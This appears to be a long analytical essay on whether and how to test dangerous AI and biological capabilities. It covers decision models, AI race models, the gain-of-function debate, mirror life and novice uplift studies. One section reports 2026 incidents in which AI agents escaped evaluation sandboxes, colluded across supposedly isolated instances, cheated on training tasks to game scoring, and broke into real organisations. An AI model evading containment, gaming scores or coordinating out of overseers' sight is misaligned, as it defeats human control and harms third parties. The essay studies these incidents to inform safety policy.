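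Cheaper safeguards also weaken the case for testing. If they cost 20 instead of 50, the careful developer should test only if the chance of a leak is below 1.5%. If the chance of an accident were 1% instead of 0.1%, the expected harm from one would be 50, more than the 40 the careful developer hopes to save, so even a perfectly secret test would not be worth running. If a leak would do ten times as much harm, the developer can tolerate only a tenth of the chance, or 0.75%. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities for real AI tests. A developer that wants a particular answer can probably find plausible-looking inputs that produce it, so it should at least have to state the inputs it used.

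The model also leaves out a benefit of testing. Besides establishing whether a capability exists, a study can show which requests get past the filters and which steps the AI helps with most, so the developer can build better safeguards. Suppose these findings raise the share of harm prevented from 0.5 to 0.7 when the capability is real. That adds 40 to the value of the study, and the careful developer can now accept a leak risk of up to 17.5%. A study that only establishes whether the capability exists is therefore much harder to justify than one that also shows how to improve the safeguards.

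Finally, the formulas describe one developer deciding alone. If several developers could run the same test, one may run it even after all the others have sensibly declined.

### When the test misses

Real tests can miss a capability that is there. For the careless developer, a miss does no extra damage, since it would have launched without safeguards anyway. Suppose the test misses one real capability in five and never raises a false alarm. The highest leak risk the careless developer should accept then falls only from 20% to about 19%.

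A false all-clear hurts the careful developer more, because it leads the developer to remove safeguards it needs. The risk of this error lowers the value of the study by pm(rL − S), or 90m. If the test misses one real capability in five, the acceptable leak risk falls by half, to 3.75%. If it misses more than one in three, the test isn't worth running even when nothing can leak. Careful developers therefore need better tests than careless ones, and they should be especially wary of tests with little elicitation, which are the most likely to miss a capability.

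In these calculations, the developer removes its safeguards after a clean result, but it may not have to. Suppose the test misses half of all real capabilities. A clean result then lowers the chance that this model is dangerous from 20% to about 11%, still above the 10% at which safeguards become worthwhile. A developer that knows how poor the test is will keep the safeguards and lose only what it spent on testing. One that treats the clean result as proof of safety will remove them, and can expect to end up 15 worse off than if it had never tested, before counting any leaks.

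This is why Good's theorem holds even when a test is unreliable, as long as the person using the result interprets it correctly. Ahmed and Salow describe a gambler who gets a free racing tip from an unreliable tipster. As long as he has an opinion about how unreliable the tipster is and bets accordingly, listening can't hurt him on average. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* drops the assumption that people are certain to update their beliefs correctly, and shows that someone who is unsure of this can be rationally required to turn down free, relevant information.

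Ahmed and Salow go further and describe a case in which looking misleads people who reason well. In their example, an unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. From a glance, you can place the hand to within one position either way. If it is at 53, you can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54, and since two of those are even, you will think the number is probably even. At every position, a glance makes the wrong answer seem more likely, so anyone offering you bets on odd or even could profit from your having looked. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that the example depends on a disputed view of what people learn from imprecise observation. An evaluation team is unlikely to be in quite this position. Neth's worry is much more relevant, since a company with a launch date has an obvious reason to read too much into a clean result. The company would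 do better to decide before the test how it will act on each possible result.

### Information that everybody gets

Public information can do harm even when nobody misuses it, as Hirshleifer showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). For example, one farmer's land might yield 200 sacks of corn in a wet year and none in a dry one, while another's does the reverse. Neither knows what the weather will be, so they agree to split whatever grows, and each can count on 100 sacks. If a perfect forecaster announces the weather before they make the deal, the farmer who is about to have a good year has no reason to share. The total harvest is the same, but instead of a certain 100 sacks, each farmer has an even chance of 200 or none.

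Hirshleifer concluded that a community of people who dislike risk would pay a knowledgeable outsider to delay an announcement until they had finished trading. He added that the announcement does no such harm if people have already made their deals, and that it may be worth its cost if they can change what they produce. In his example, each person can give up one unit of corn today for 2.5 units next year, but the investment yields corn in only one of two possible states of the world, which the person must choose in advance. A forecast lets everyone choose the right state. *The Two Faces of Information* models both effects together. Public information helps people protect themselves against shocks, but it also stops them from trading risks with one another, and under some conditions even free and accurate information leaves society worse off.

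A capability test that leads developers to add safeguards is useful in the same way as a forecast that lets farmers change their crops. A test that mostly shows who is ahead can instead ruin a deal, as a forecast can. Two AI companies that don't know which will win might both agree to share the profits or to stop at some level of capability, since either could lose. Once published tests show which company is ahead, that company has less reason to sign. If Hirshleifer's point about timing carries over, such companies should make the agreement before they compare their models.

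### Racing against a known rival

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models what competitors do without such an agreement. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is ability minus safety, wins. Its AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

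A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much ability matters in deciding the race, and when it is low, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three states of knowledge. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

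| Situation | No team knows any ability, even its own | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals, ability matters a lot (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Milder rivals, cutting corners matters a lot (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both rows. A team that knows nothing about its own ability has no special reason to gamble. Once teams know their own ability, the weak ones take risks to compensate. In the first row, a team with an ability of 1 sets its safety at a half, so it accepts an even chance of disaster if it wins. When teams can also see each other's ability, safety depends on the gap between the top two. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival sets its safety at 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster, but one that is a full point ahead can be completely safe. Milder rivals cut safety less at any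 given gap, which is why public knowledge is less dangerous than private knowledge in the second row.

This doesn't justify skipping biology tests. "Ability" in the model means ability to win the race, and a company that has never tested its AI system for help with pathogens still knows roughly how it compares with its rivals at programming or mathematics. The model is more relevant to publishing results that rank companies against each other.

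Even that conclusion depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead assume that the chance of winning rises with the size of the lead. (The Centre for the Governance of AI has an earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.) The chance rises more steeply when a parameter they call decisiveness is higher. A lead of half a point gives the leader a 62% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and over 99% if it is 10.

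Emery-Xu and colleagues found that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposite effects. Rivals compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they discover that they are close. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, meaning that the outcome depends mostly on capability rather than luck. When luck plays a larger part, the calming effect is stronger and publicity makes the race safer. The researchers give the atomic bomb as an example of harm caused by ignorance, since American fear of a German bomb helped to put speed ahead of safety. In 1947 *Newsweek* quoted Albert Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

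It is unclear which of these situations AI companies are in. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology improves on an existing one, because effort then turns into progress more predictably. That describes much of today's AI development fairly well. But high decisiveness also implies that a small lead settles the contest, and AI companies have overtaken one another many times.

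Both models also treat the race as a single decision, whereas real companies can watch each other and adjust. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that choose how fast to advance as they observe each other's progress. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they found that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a moderate pace. A firm that can't see its rival slowing down has little reason to slow down itself. Some concealment may be unavoidable, because companies use models internally before they release them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) therefore includes a delay between when a company develops a capability and when others can observe it. Publishing results may help companies hold each other to a slower pace, a benefit the older models leave out.

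### Does sharing results speed AI up?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped start the evaluation group ARC Evals (now METR), made a broader case for openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He argued that the group should publish its test tasks, the results for particular AI agents, and frank accounts of what those agents could and couldn't do. An agent is a language model with added software that lets it carry out multi-step tasks. He even supported publishing small improvements to an agent's design when they were hard to separate from the results.

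Christiano's main reason was that people are likely to underestimate AI. A developer that underestimates it will spend too little on security, and even a cautious one may wrongly believe that its model cannot tell a test from real use. Governments also react to what they think AI can do, so without good information they may wait for a disaster before acting. He thought that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by "tens of percent".

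The standard objection is that sharing speeds up development. Investors who learn that models are better than they thought will put in more money, and researchers who learn exactly where models fail will know what to fix. That leaves less time to prepare for dangerous systems. Christiano accepted that both effects are real, but made the "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times as large as the harm.

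Part of his reply was that faster progress now leads to slower progress later, because people use up the easy improvements sooner. He guessed that speeding AI up by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day of preparation is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, and perhaps far more. If the later half day is worth twice as much, it makes up for the day lost now, and the speed-up does no net harm. If only a fifth of a day is regained, a later day has to be worth five times as much as a day now to make up for the loss. Christiano had no measurements for either number, and said the post was not a complete or convincing argument.

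His point about who learns from the results is more persuasive. People who build language models already have a good sense of what the models can do, and those most eager to push ahead need no further encouragement. Legislators, journalists and scientists in other fields know much less, so they learn more from a published test. If that is right, sharing results does more to improve oversight than to speed up research. This would be less true of a result that showed developers how to fix a weakness they had not understood.

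Christiano was also concerned with a different kind of ignorance from the one in the race models. He worried that developers don't know how dangerous their systems are. In *Racing to the Precipice*, every team knows exactly how much danger it accepts when it cuts safety, but it may not know where it stands in the race. Publishing a finding that all current models can defeat a common safeguard would address Christiano's worry without revealing who is ahead. A ranking of the most capable models would do more to provoke a race.

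His estimate of five to ten times also doesn't apply to every dangerous capability. He was writing mainly about AI systems that might escape human control. A would-be bioterrorist would learn very little from a score for how well an agent completes long tasks, but could learn a great deal from a transcript in which a model solves someone's problems with a pathogen. For a biology test, most of the harm in H comes from such details, but a government deciding whether to require safeguards may need to know only that the model crossed a threshold.

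## Research that creates the danger it studies

Some studies create something dangerous, usually because the researchers want to know how bad it would be before someone else makes it. Virologists have argued about this since 2011 in the debate over gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most such experiments endanger nobody, but a few make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious. An AI developer that trains a model to be as harmful as possible, in order to measure the harm, faces much the same objection, that the research creates the danger it studies.

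The objection has three premises:

1. The study produces a danger that would not otherwise exist.
2. Nobody can contain that danger reliably enough, given the harm it could do.
3. Researchers could get the knowledge more safely, or the knowledge is not worth the risk.

The argument depends on all three premises. A deadly virus that never leaves the laboratory hurts nobody, and a real risk can be worth taking for knowledge that people badly need and can't get any other way.

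### Bird flu in ferrets

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, the virologist who later criticized the botulinum papers, told a conference in Malta that his Dutch team had made H5N1 bird flu contagious in ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Natural H5N1 rarely passed between people, but it was very dangerous to catch. Lewis and colleagues cite World Health Organization figures of 454 deaths among 860 confirmed cases since 2003. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. Supporters of the work said it would show health authorities which mutations to look for in bird flu.

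The US government's biosecurity advisory board feared that the list of mutations would help someone build a weapon, so it initially recommended against publishing. Early in 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days while people debated it. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the pause lasted more than eight months. The board changed its mind after seeing fuller versions of the papers, and journals published both papers that year.

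The experiments created a new danger, though three points make it smaller and less certain. Fouchier's virus, which was kept in a freezer, had a combination of mutations that nobody had seen in any virus before 2011. Lewis and colleagues point out that the mutations had all occurred in natural strains already, though never all in the same one, so a similar virus might have been evolving naturally. None of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died of it. Scientists also disagree about how well ferrets predict what a virus will do in people, a question that *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* examines.

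Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, makes a broader reply in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), arguing that policymakers worry about research far less dangerous than the viruses evolving in "nature's gigantic lab". She may be right about which danger is greater, and if so, governments should spend more on monitoring natural viruses. But an escaped virus would add to the natural danger, which exists whatever laboratories do.

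### How often would a laboratory start a pandemic?

In October 2014, after mishaps with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. The pause lasted until December 2017. Two months into it, Lipsitch and Inglesby tried to calculate the risk in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They strongly supported most research on deadly germs, since almost all of it can be done with negligible risk of an epidemic, but they objected to creating new strains that could cause a pandemic.

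Their calculation multiplied two numbers. Records from American high-containment laboratories suggested about one accidental infection for every 500 laboratory-years, and earlier outbreak models put the chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrollable epidemic at between 5% and 60%. This gives a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% that a laboratory doing such work will cause a pandemic in a given year. They thought such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the dispute, repeats their conclusion that each laboratory-year carries an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. (The low ends of the two ranges actually multiply to 200, but even that is a lot of deaths for one year of work in one laboratory.)

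In *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) used the same accident data to conclude that work like his would cause a pandemic about once every 33 billion years. He argued that his laboratory was much safer than the ones in the records because his staff worked in pairs when handling animals, kept the virus inside sealed cabinets, wore masks and were vaccinated against H5N1.

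He was right that the average accident rate for laboratories handling all sorts of germs may be a poor guide to the risk at one with exceptional precautions. But getting from one infection in 500 laboratory-years to one pandemic in 33 billion requires the precautions to multiply each other's effect. Two safeguards that each fail one time in a thousand will both fail one time in a million only if the failures are unrelated, and a tired or badly managed team may neglect both on the same day.

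A figure that small also leaves no room for error in the reasoning behind it. Suppose there is one chance in a million that Fouchier overlooked something, and that the true risk is 0.01% a year, the lowest figure his critics gave. That possibility alone adds a risk of one in ten billion a year, more than three times his estimate.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, added a statistical objection. American laboratories working with the most tightly regulated germs had reported no accidental viral infections between 2004 and 2010. But if the chance of an accident is p a year, the chance of n years in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ, which falls to 5% only when pn reaches 3. After n years without an accident, any rate up to about 3/n is therefore plausible. For example, 1,500 laboratory-years without an infection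 cannot rule out a rate of one every 500 laboratory-years. They also noted that infections had occurred in comparable laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom, and that laboratories commonly fail to report them.

The record of laboratory accidents contains evidence for both sides. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* counts 639 reports of releases from American laboratories between 2004 and 2010, of which 11 involved infections. Nobody died or infected anyone else. However, *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* cites more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens worldwide between 1975 and 2016, including three SARS outbreaks that started in laboratories. None of the three became an epidemic, but SARS is easier to stop than flu.

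During the funding pause, the government commissioned a much longer assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports Gryphon's estimate for all such research in the United States, then doubles it to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four on the assumption that three quarters of the work happens in other countries.

| Estimate | What it covers | Chance of a pandemic |
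|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | One laboratory | 0.01% to 0.1% a year |
| Fouchier | Work with his laboratory's precautions | Once in 33 billion years |
| Gryphon Scientific | Accidents in all US research of this kind | 0.002% to 0.1% a year |
| Gryphon's figure, scaled up | Accidents and misuse worldwide | 0.016% to 0.8% a year |

Over 50 years, the last row adds up to a chance of between 1% and 33%. The scaling factors are rough guesses, and the range is too wide to settle whether the risk is tolerable, but it does make it hard to call the risk negligible.

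### Could anyone learn the same thing more safely?

In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) applied a rule from the Nuremberg Code, the principles for human experiments that judges drew up after the Nazi doctors' trial. Under this rule, an experiment that endangers human life must offer benefits that outweigh the danger and that can't be obtained by safer means. They thought the ferret experiments failed on both counts. They argued that other methods, such as studying single viral proteins or comparing strains that already infect people, would be safer and do more for surveillance and vaccines.

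But studying a single protein cannot show whether a whole virus will spread through the air, which is what Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to find out. The answer could help only if health authorities collected samples from birds quickly enough to spot the mutations, and if the same mutations mattered in other strains. So the strength of the objection depends on what the researchers are trying to learn. Safer methods may be enough to develop a better vaccine, but they probably can't prove that H5N1 can become contagious in mammals, and someone would have to decide how valuable that proof is.

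By January 2015, Lipsitch had decided that the research should end altogether. He wrote that it was "exceptionally risky" and had little benefit for public health. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dangerous pathogen research should be stopped for good* summarizes his argument. In 2017 the government instead resumed funding, with a special review for each risky proposal.

### The American policy of 2026

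The covid pandemic revived the argument, since some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for suspect projects and write stricter rules. The United States Government (2026) issued the result, its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20. The policy names seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
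- weakening natural immunity or vaccination against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- helping it survive or spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

| Type of research | Can it get federal money? |
|---|---|
| It seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the seven outcomes, and could seriously harm society | No |
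| It "could potentially" result in one of them, with the same stakes | Only after an independent review body has concluded that it does not belong in the prohibited class |
| It is purely computational, even if it designs new biological agents | Yes, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern |

The ferret experiments would clearly fall into the first row. The policy now prohibits all such work instead of weighing each project's benefits against its risks, because it assumes the benefits do not exceed the risks. Yet a footnote adds that some research will help to develop medical treatments and that this benefit "should be weighed" against the possible harm. Scientists have little guidance on how to reconcile this instruction with the prohibition.

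The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects that the policy's boundary between prohibited and reviewable work is ambiguous (ASM, 2026). The policy says that research has "the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", but it never defines "substantial risk". A scientist who misjudges the boundary can lose federal funding for up to five years. Even Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter rules for over a decade, says in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that officials could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall thinks the policy is intended to discourage infectious disease research in general.

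There is some evidence of a chilling effect, though it comes from the 2025 order. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, says that 40 projects suspended under that order will stay suspended for now, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. In a letter on behalf of 40 organizations, ASM (2025) had already complained that the suspensions covered research long regarded as essential to public health.

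Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, dismisses these worries. He says that most of the seven categories date back to a 2004 expert report, and asks why the National Institutes of Health would want to discourage the research it exists to fund. But a policy can deter useful work without anyone intending it to, because a scientist who risks losing federal money for five years has good reason to stay well away from an unclear boundary.

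The policy excludes outcomes that experts consider possible but "highly unlikely". The mousepox researchers had thought a dangerous result unlikely, so a similar proposal today might never reach the independent reviewers. If the experiment then produced a vaccine-resistant virus, the scientists would have to stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Stopping would prevent a second experiment, but the first result would already exist.

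The policy's treatment of computational work matters most for AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will monitor AI in biology through a group of agencies rather than ban funding for it. In effect, the rules tolerate a dangerous design until somebody proposes to make the organism. This is reasonable if the laboratory work is the hard part, but it seems inconsistent with the policy's definition of serious harm, which mentions information hazards.

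### Mirror life

The policy also bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms, which nobody has yet made. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins are built from left-handed components and DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the *Science* article *Confronting risks of mirror life* that such a bacterium might be catastrophic. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. If it could also find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

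Some of the scientists who warned against making mirror cells had been working towards making them. The group thought a mirror cell was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody make one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. They reached this conclusion without building anything dangerous, by using existing knowledge of immunity, ecology and chemistry, which they set out in a technical report of about 300 pages.

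Their analysis could be wrong. A mirror bacterium might starve in the wild, for example, because most food has the wrong handedness for it. Scientists are divided over whether a ban is premature. But researchers can test parts of the argument safely by exposing immune cells to individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. The only experiment that would settle the question could not be undone. Showing that disaster is a serious possibility is enough to justify not building something with modest expected benefits.

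The H5N1 research had a different purpose. Health authorities wanted to know which mutations to look for in a virus that already existed, and they could not learn that from a general argument that it might become contagious. Analysis can replace an experiment better when people are deciding whether to create a danger than when they have to defend against one that may arrive anyway.

### Measuring an AI capability and increasing it

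Testing a finished AI model leaves its abilities unchanged, like testing a virus collected from the wild. Training the model on hazardous material is more like gain-of-function research, because it can add dangerous abilities. Researchers can also create a danger without making an existing system more capable, by giving it a harmful goal.

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and three co-authors describe how they generated designs for possible chemical weapons while studying that risk. Urbina worked for a small American company whose software designs candidate medicines and normally avoids toxic ones. A Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons had asked the company how someone might misuse its technology. The team set the software to seek toxicity instead, and in less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold.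 These included known nerve agents and many new compounds that the software predicted would be even more toxic. The team did not make any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many could be made or would be as toxic as predicted.

The exercise added little to what the software could do, but it produced a list of possible weapons and, once published, proof that the approach works. The researchers wrote that they could easily erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. They could probably have given their warning with less. A program that predicts toxicity in order to avoid it can obviously help someone who wants toxicity, and a few minutes' output would have shown this as well as 40,000 molecules did. But the researchers admitted that in decades of designing drugs they had never thought about misuse. People in their field may have needed a concrete demonstration before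 they took the danger seriously, just as the mousepox paper alarmed people when the four earlier ones had not.

Before releasing gpt-oss as an open-weight model in August 2025, OpenAI deliberately made a more dangerous version of it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace and colleagues, describes the study, which tested what a capable attacker could achieve by retraining the downloaded weights. For biology, the researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on exercises in breaking into simulated systems. They then compared these worst-case versions with other companies' open-weight models and with OpenAI's own closed models.

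Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" danger level in both fields. In biology, it might have been slightly ahead of existing open-weight models. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

The argument that this study created a new danger is weak. Others could do the same training after the release, so OpenAI produced a dangerous version only slightly before anyone else who wanted one could. OpenAI also kept that version to itself, and it had no obviously safer way to learn what retraining would do.

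The result still has limits. "Worst case" means the worst that one team achieved in 2025, and attackers' methods may improve. The standard also shifts when a model is compared with those already available. If each release is allowed to be slightly more capable than the last, many acceptable increases can add up to one that nobody would have accepted in a single release.

The case for such training is much weaker if a developer never intends to release the weights. A harmful version of a closed model has no public equivalent, so a thief would gain something that nobody else could easily make. The developer may still want to know how dangerous the model would be if stolen, but can learn a good deal from a version that simply doesn't refuse requests. Before training the model on hazardous material, the developer should have a specific decision in mind.

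### Where the comparison with pathogens fails

A dangerous model is easier to contain than a dangerous virus in one respect. Stolen model weights do nothing until someone runs them on suitable hardware, whereas a virus spreads from person to person on its own. A developer can delete the model and a virologist can destroy the sample when a study ends, but by then a worker may have unknowingly carried the virus home.

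After a leak, though, the weights may be harder to get rid of than a virus. Anyone who has them can make perfect copies at almost no cost, and no one can be sure of finding every copy. The laboratory outbreaks of SARS ended once health workers had isolated the patients, but a leaked file can stay on a stranger's hard drive indefinitely and may become more useful as hardware gets cheaper.

Research on dangerous AI capabilities most resembles virus research in who bears the risk. Someone living near a virus laboratory, or using a website that an AI agent attacks, never agreed to take part in an experiment. In both fields, the people who estimate the risk usually want the work to go ahead, and they have only a short record of accidents to base their estimates on. Until recently, AI developers had almost no such record.

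### Agents that left their tests

That changed in 2026. The first evidence came from cyber evaluations, which give AI agents a hacking task in what should be a closed environment. METR examined OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test was scored.

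There had been warnings. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI had accidentally given some impossible tasks to models in training a few weeks earlier, and the models had used shared systems to coordinate and cheat. OpenAI discovered this only because it caused an outage. The company fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the break-in.

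On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the incidents dated back to April and that harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic then suspended its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It later resumed the evaluations.

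These cases are strong evidence against assuming that containment works, though calculating an accident rate would also require the number of similar tests that went well. At Anthropic, containment failed because of ordinary mistakes in setting up the tests, which better training and a check by a second person might have prevented. At OpenAI, the agents found and used a previously unknown software flaw. Fouchier's calculation required his safeguards to fail independently, which is even harder to assume for an AI agent. Unlike a virus, a capable agent with a reason to get out can look for a way past one barrier after another.

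The delay in disclosure is also worrying. If Anthropic's first incident happened in April and the public heard of it at the end of July, other incidents may be undiscovered or undisclosed, much as laboratory infections go unreported.

This evidence applies mainly to tests in which an agent can act on computer systems. When a model only answers written biology questions, its transcripts can leak, but it can't break into anyone's network, so the Hugging Face incident doesn't justify a developer's decision to skip that kind of test.

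### Test less, or contain better

The incidents could be read as a reason for companies to run fewer of these tests. That makes most sense for a model already known to be dangerously good at hacking, since another evaluation may not change the developer's plans. OpenAI's experience also suggests that developers can't rely on fixing containment as they go, since its agents got around the first fix within days. Anthropic's suspension was a temporary reduction in testing, and while it lasted, the company had less information about what its models could do.

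CSIS instead recommends better containment, including stricter network controls around evaluations. It also asks Congress to fund secure ranges for cyber tests and controlled facilities for biological ones. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, makes a similar argument about pathogens in CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, calling for investment in safe facilities and training rather than prohibition. CSIS concedes, however, that a safe test can't perfectly reproduce a real network or a real crisis, so a well-contained model may appear less dangerous than it is.

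For pathogens, testing less reduces the danger. Nobody sells a contagious form of H5N1, so it will exist only if scientists make it or nature produces it. Cancelling a test of an AI agent, however, leaves the capable model in place, and the company will probably keep training and using it. The coordination that preceded the Hugging Face attack began in training. In September 2026, another OpenAI agent got past internet restrictions, again during a training run. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company responded by pausing all other training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models.

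That pause applied to the source of the danger as well as the test. A company that cancels only its evaluations still has agents capable of breaking out, and fewer people watching for breakouts. If it can't contain a model well enough to test it, it can hardly claim to contain it well enough to train it or let it use tools. It should stop testing, training and tool use until containment improves, then test the model before doing anything else with it.

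## Biological, chemical and nuclear capabilities that cannot be tested directly

A developer can test whether a model can break into a computer network by having it attack a copy, but there is no equivalent test for weapons of mass destruction. The obvious experiment would be an uplift study that compares people trying to build a weapon with and without a model's help. No one may run this study, because any participant who succeeded would have built a real weapon.

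"You can't test biology end to end," said Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* in September 2026. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, which tests models for AI companies, added that a jump in hacking ability is easy to detect, but detecting one in biology would typically take "costly and slow" laboratory experiments.

Some of the risk therefore has to stay unstudied. But an attacker would have to choose an agent, obtain or make it, produce enough of it and release it, and testers can study harmless versions of many of these steps. Being unable to test a biological attack from start to finish doesn't explain why a developer skipped the steps it could have tested.

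### What the law rules out

The legal risk that Bengio and colleagues describe in the International AI Safety Report is greatest for real-world uplift studies, where participants carry out the work instead of describing it. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention allow some work for protective purposes, but a researcher can't be sure that a prosecutor or a foreign government would accept that a safety study has such a purpose. The report adds that the treaties make it hard to find out whether AI-designed toxins would work. Researchers therefore often choose proxy tasks such as making ordinary medicines or growing low-risk bacteria.

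Secrecy is the bigger obstacle with nuclear weapons. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act by default restricts information about how to design them, even if the person who worked it out never had access to government secrets. An outside evaluator would need to know the answers to write a good exam, but then couldn't publish it. A company that asks its model how to build a nuclear bomb can't tell whether the reply is correct unless somebody with a security clearance reads it.

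Governments can do some of this testing. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues cite an October 2024 memorandum in which the White House told the Department of Defense to run classified evaluations of whether advanced models could worsen deliberate biological threats. Such tests can use secret data, but the public may never learn the results.

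### Four substitutes

Evaluators have four main ways to get around the missing experiment.

| Substitute | What testers can infer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Whether the model knows the facts and can spot mistakes in a procedure | Whether a novice would ask the right questions, and all the practical work |
| Computer-based tasks | Whether a model, or a person using one, can do the planning and design | Getting materials and working with them |
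| Harmless laboratory work | Whether a model helps people with practical skills | Obtaining a dangerous agent, producing enough of it and releasing it |
| Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful help from a model | What a skilled person can get out of it despite its safeguards | What that person could have found without it, and whether a novice could use the answers |

Knowledge questions are the easiest tests to run. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has questions about fixing problems in virology laboratories, and Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of experts on it. A low score is somewhat reassuring, since a model without knowledge of a subject can hardly teach it, but only if the testers tried hard to draw the knowledge out and the model didn't underperform on purpose.

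A high score is harder to interpret because specialists write the questions in technical language. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that a novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested how much the models help novices. They gave people with little or no experience of complex biology eight sets of hard problems to solve with either several leading models or only the internet. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between the two conditions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each under a single condition. Participants had up to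 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of roughly three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio.

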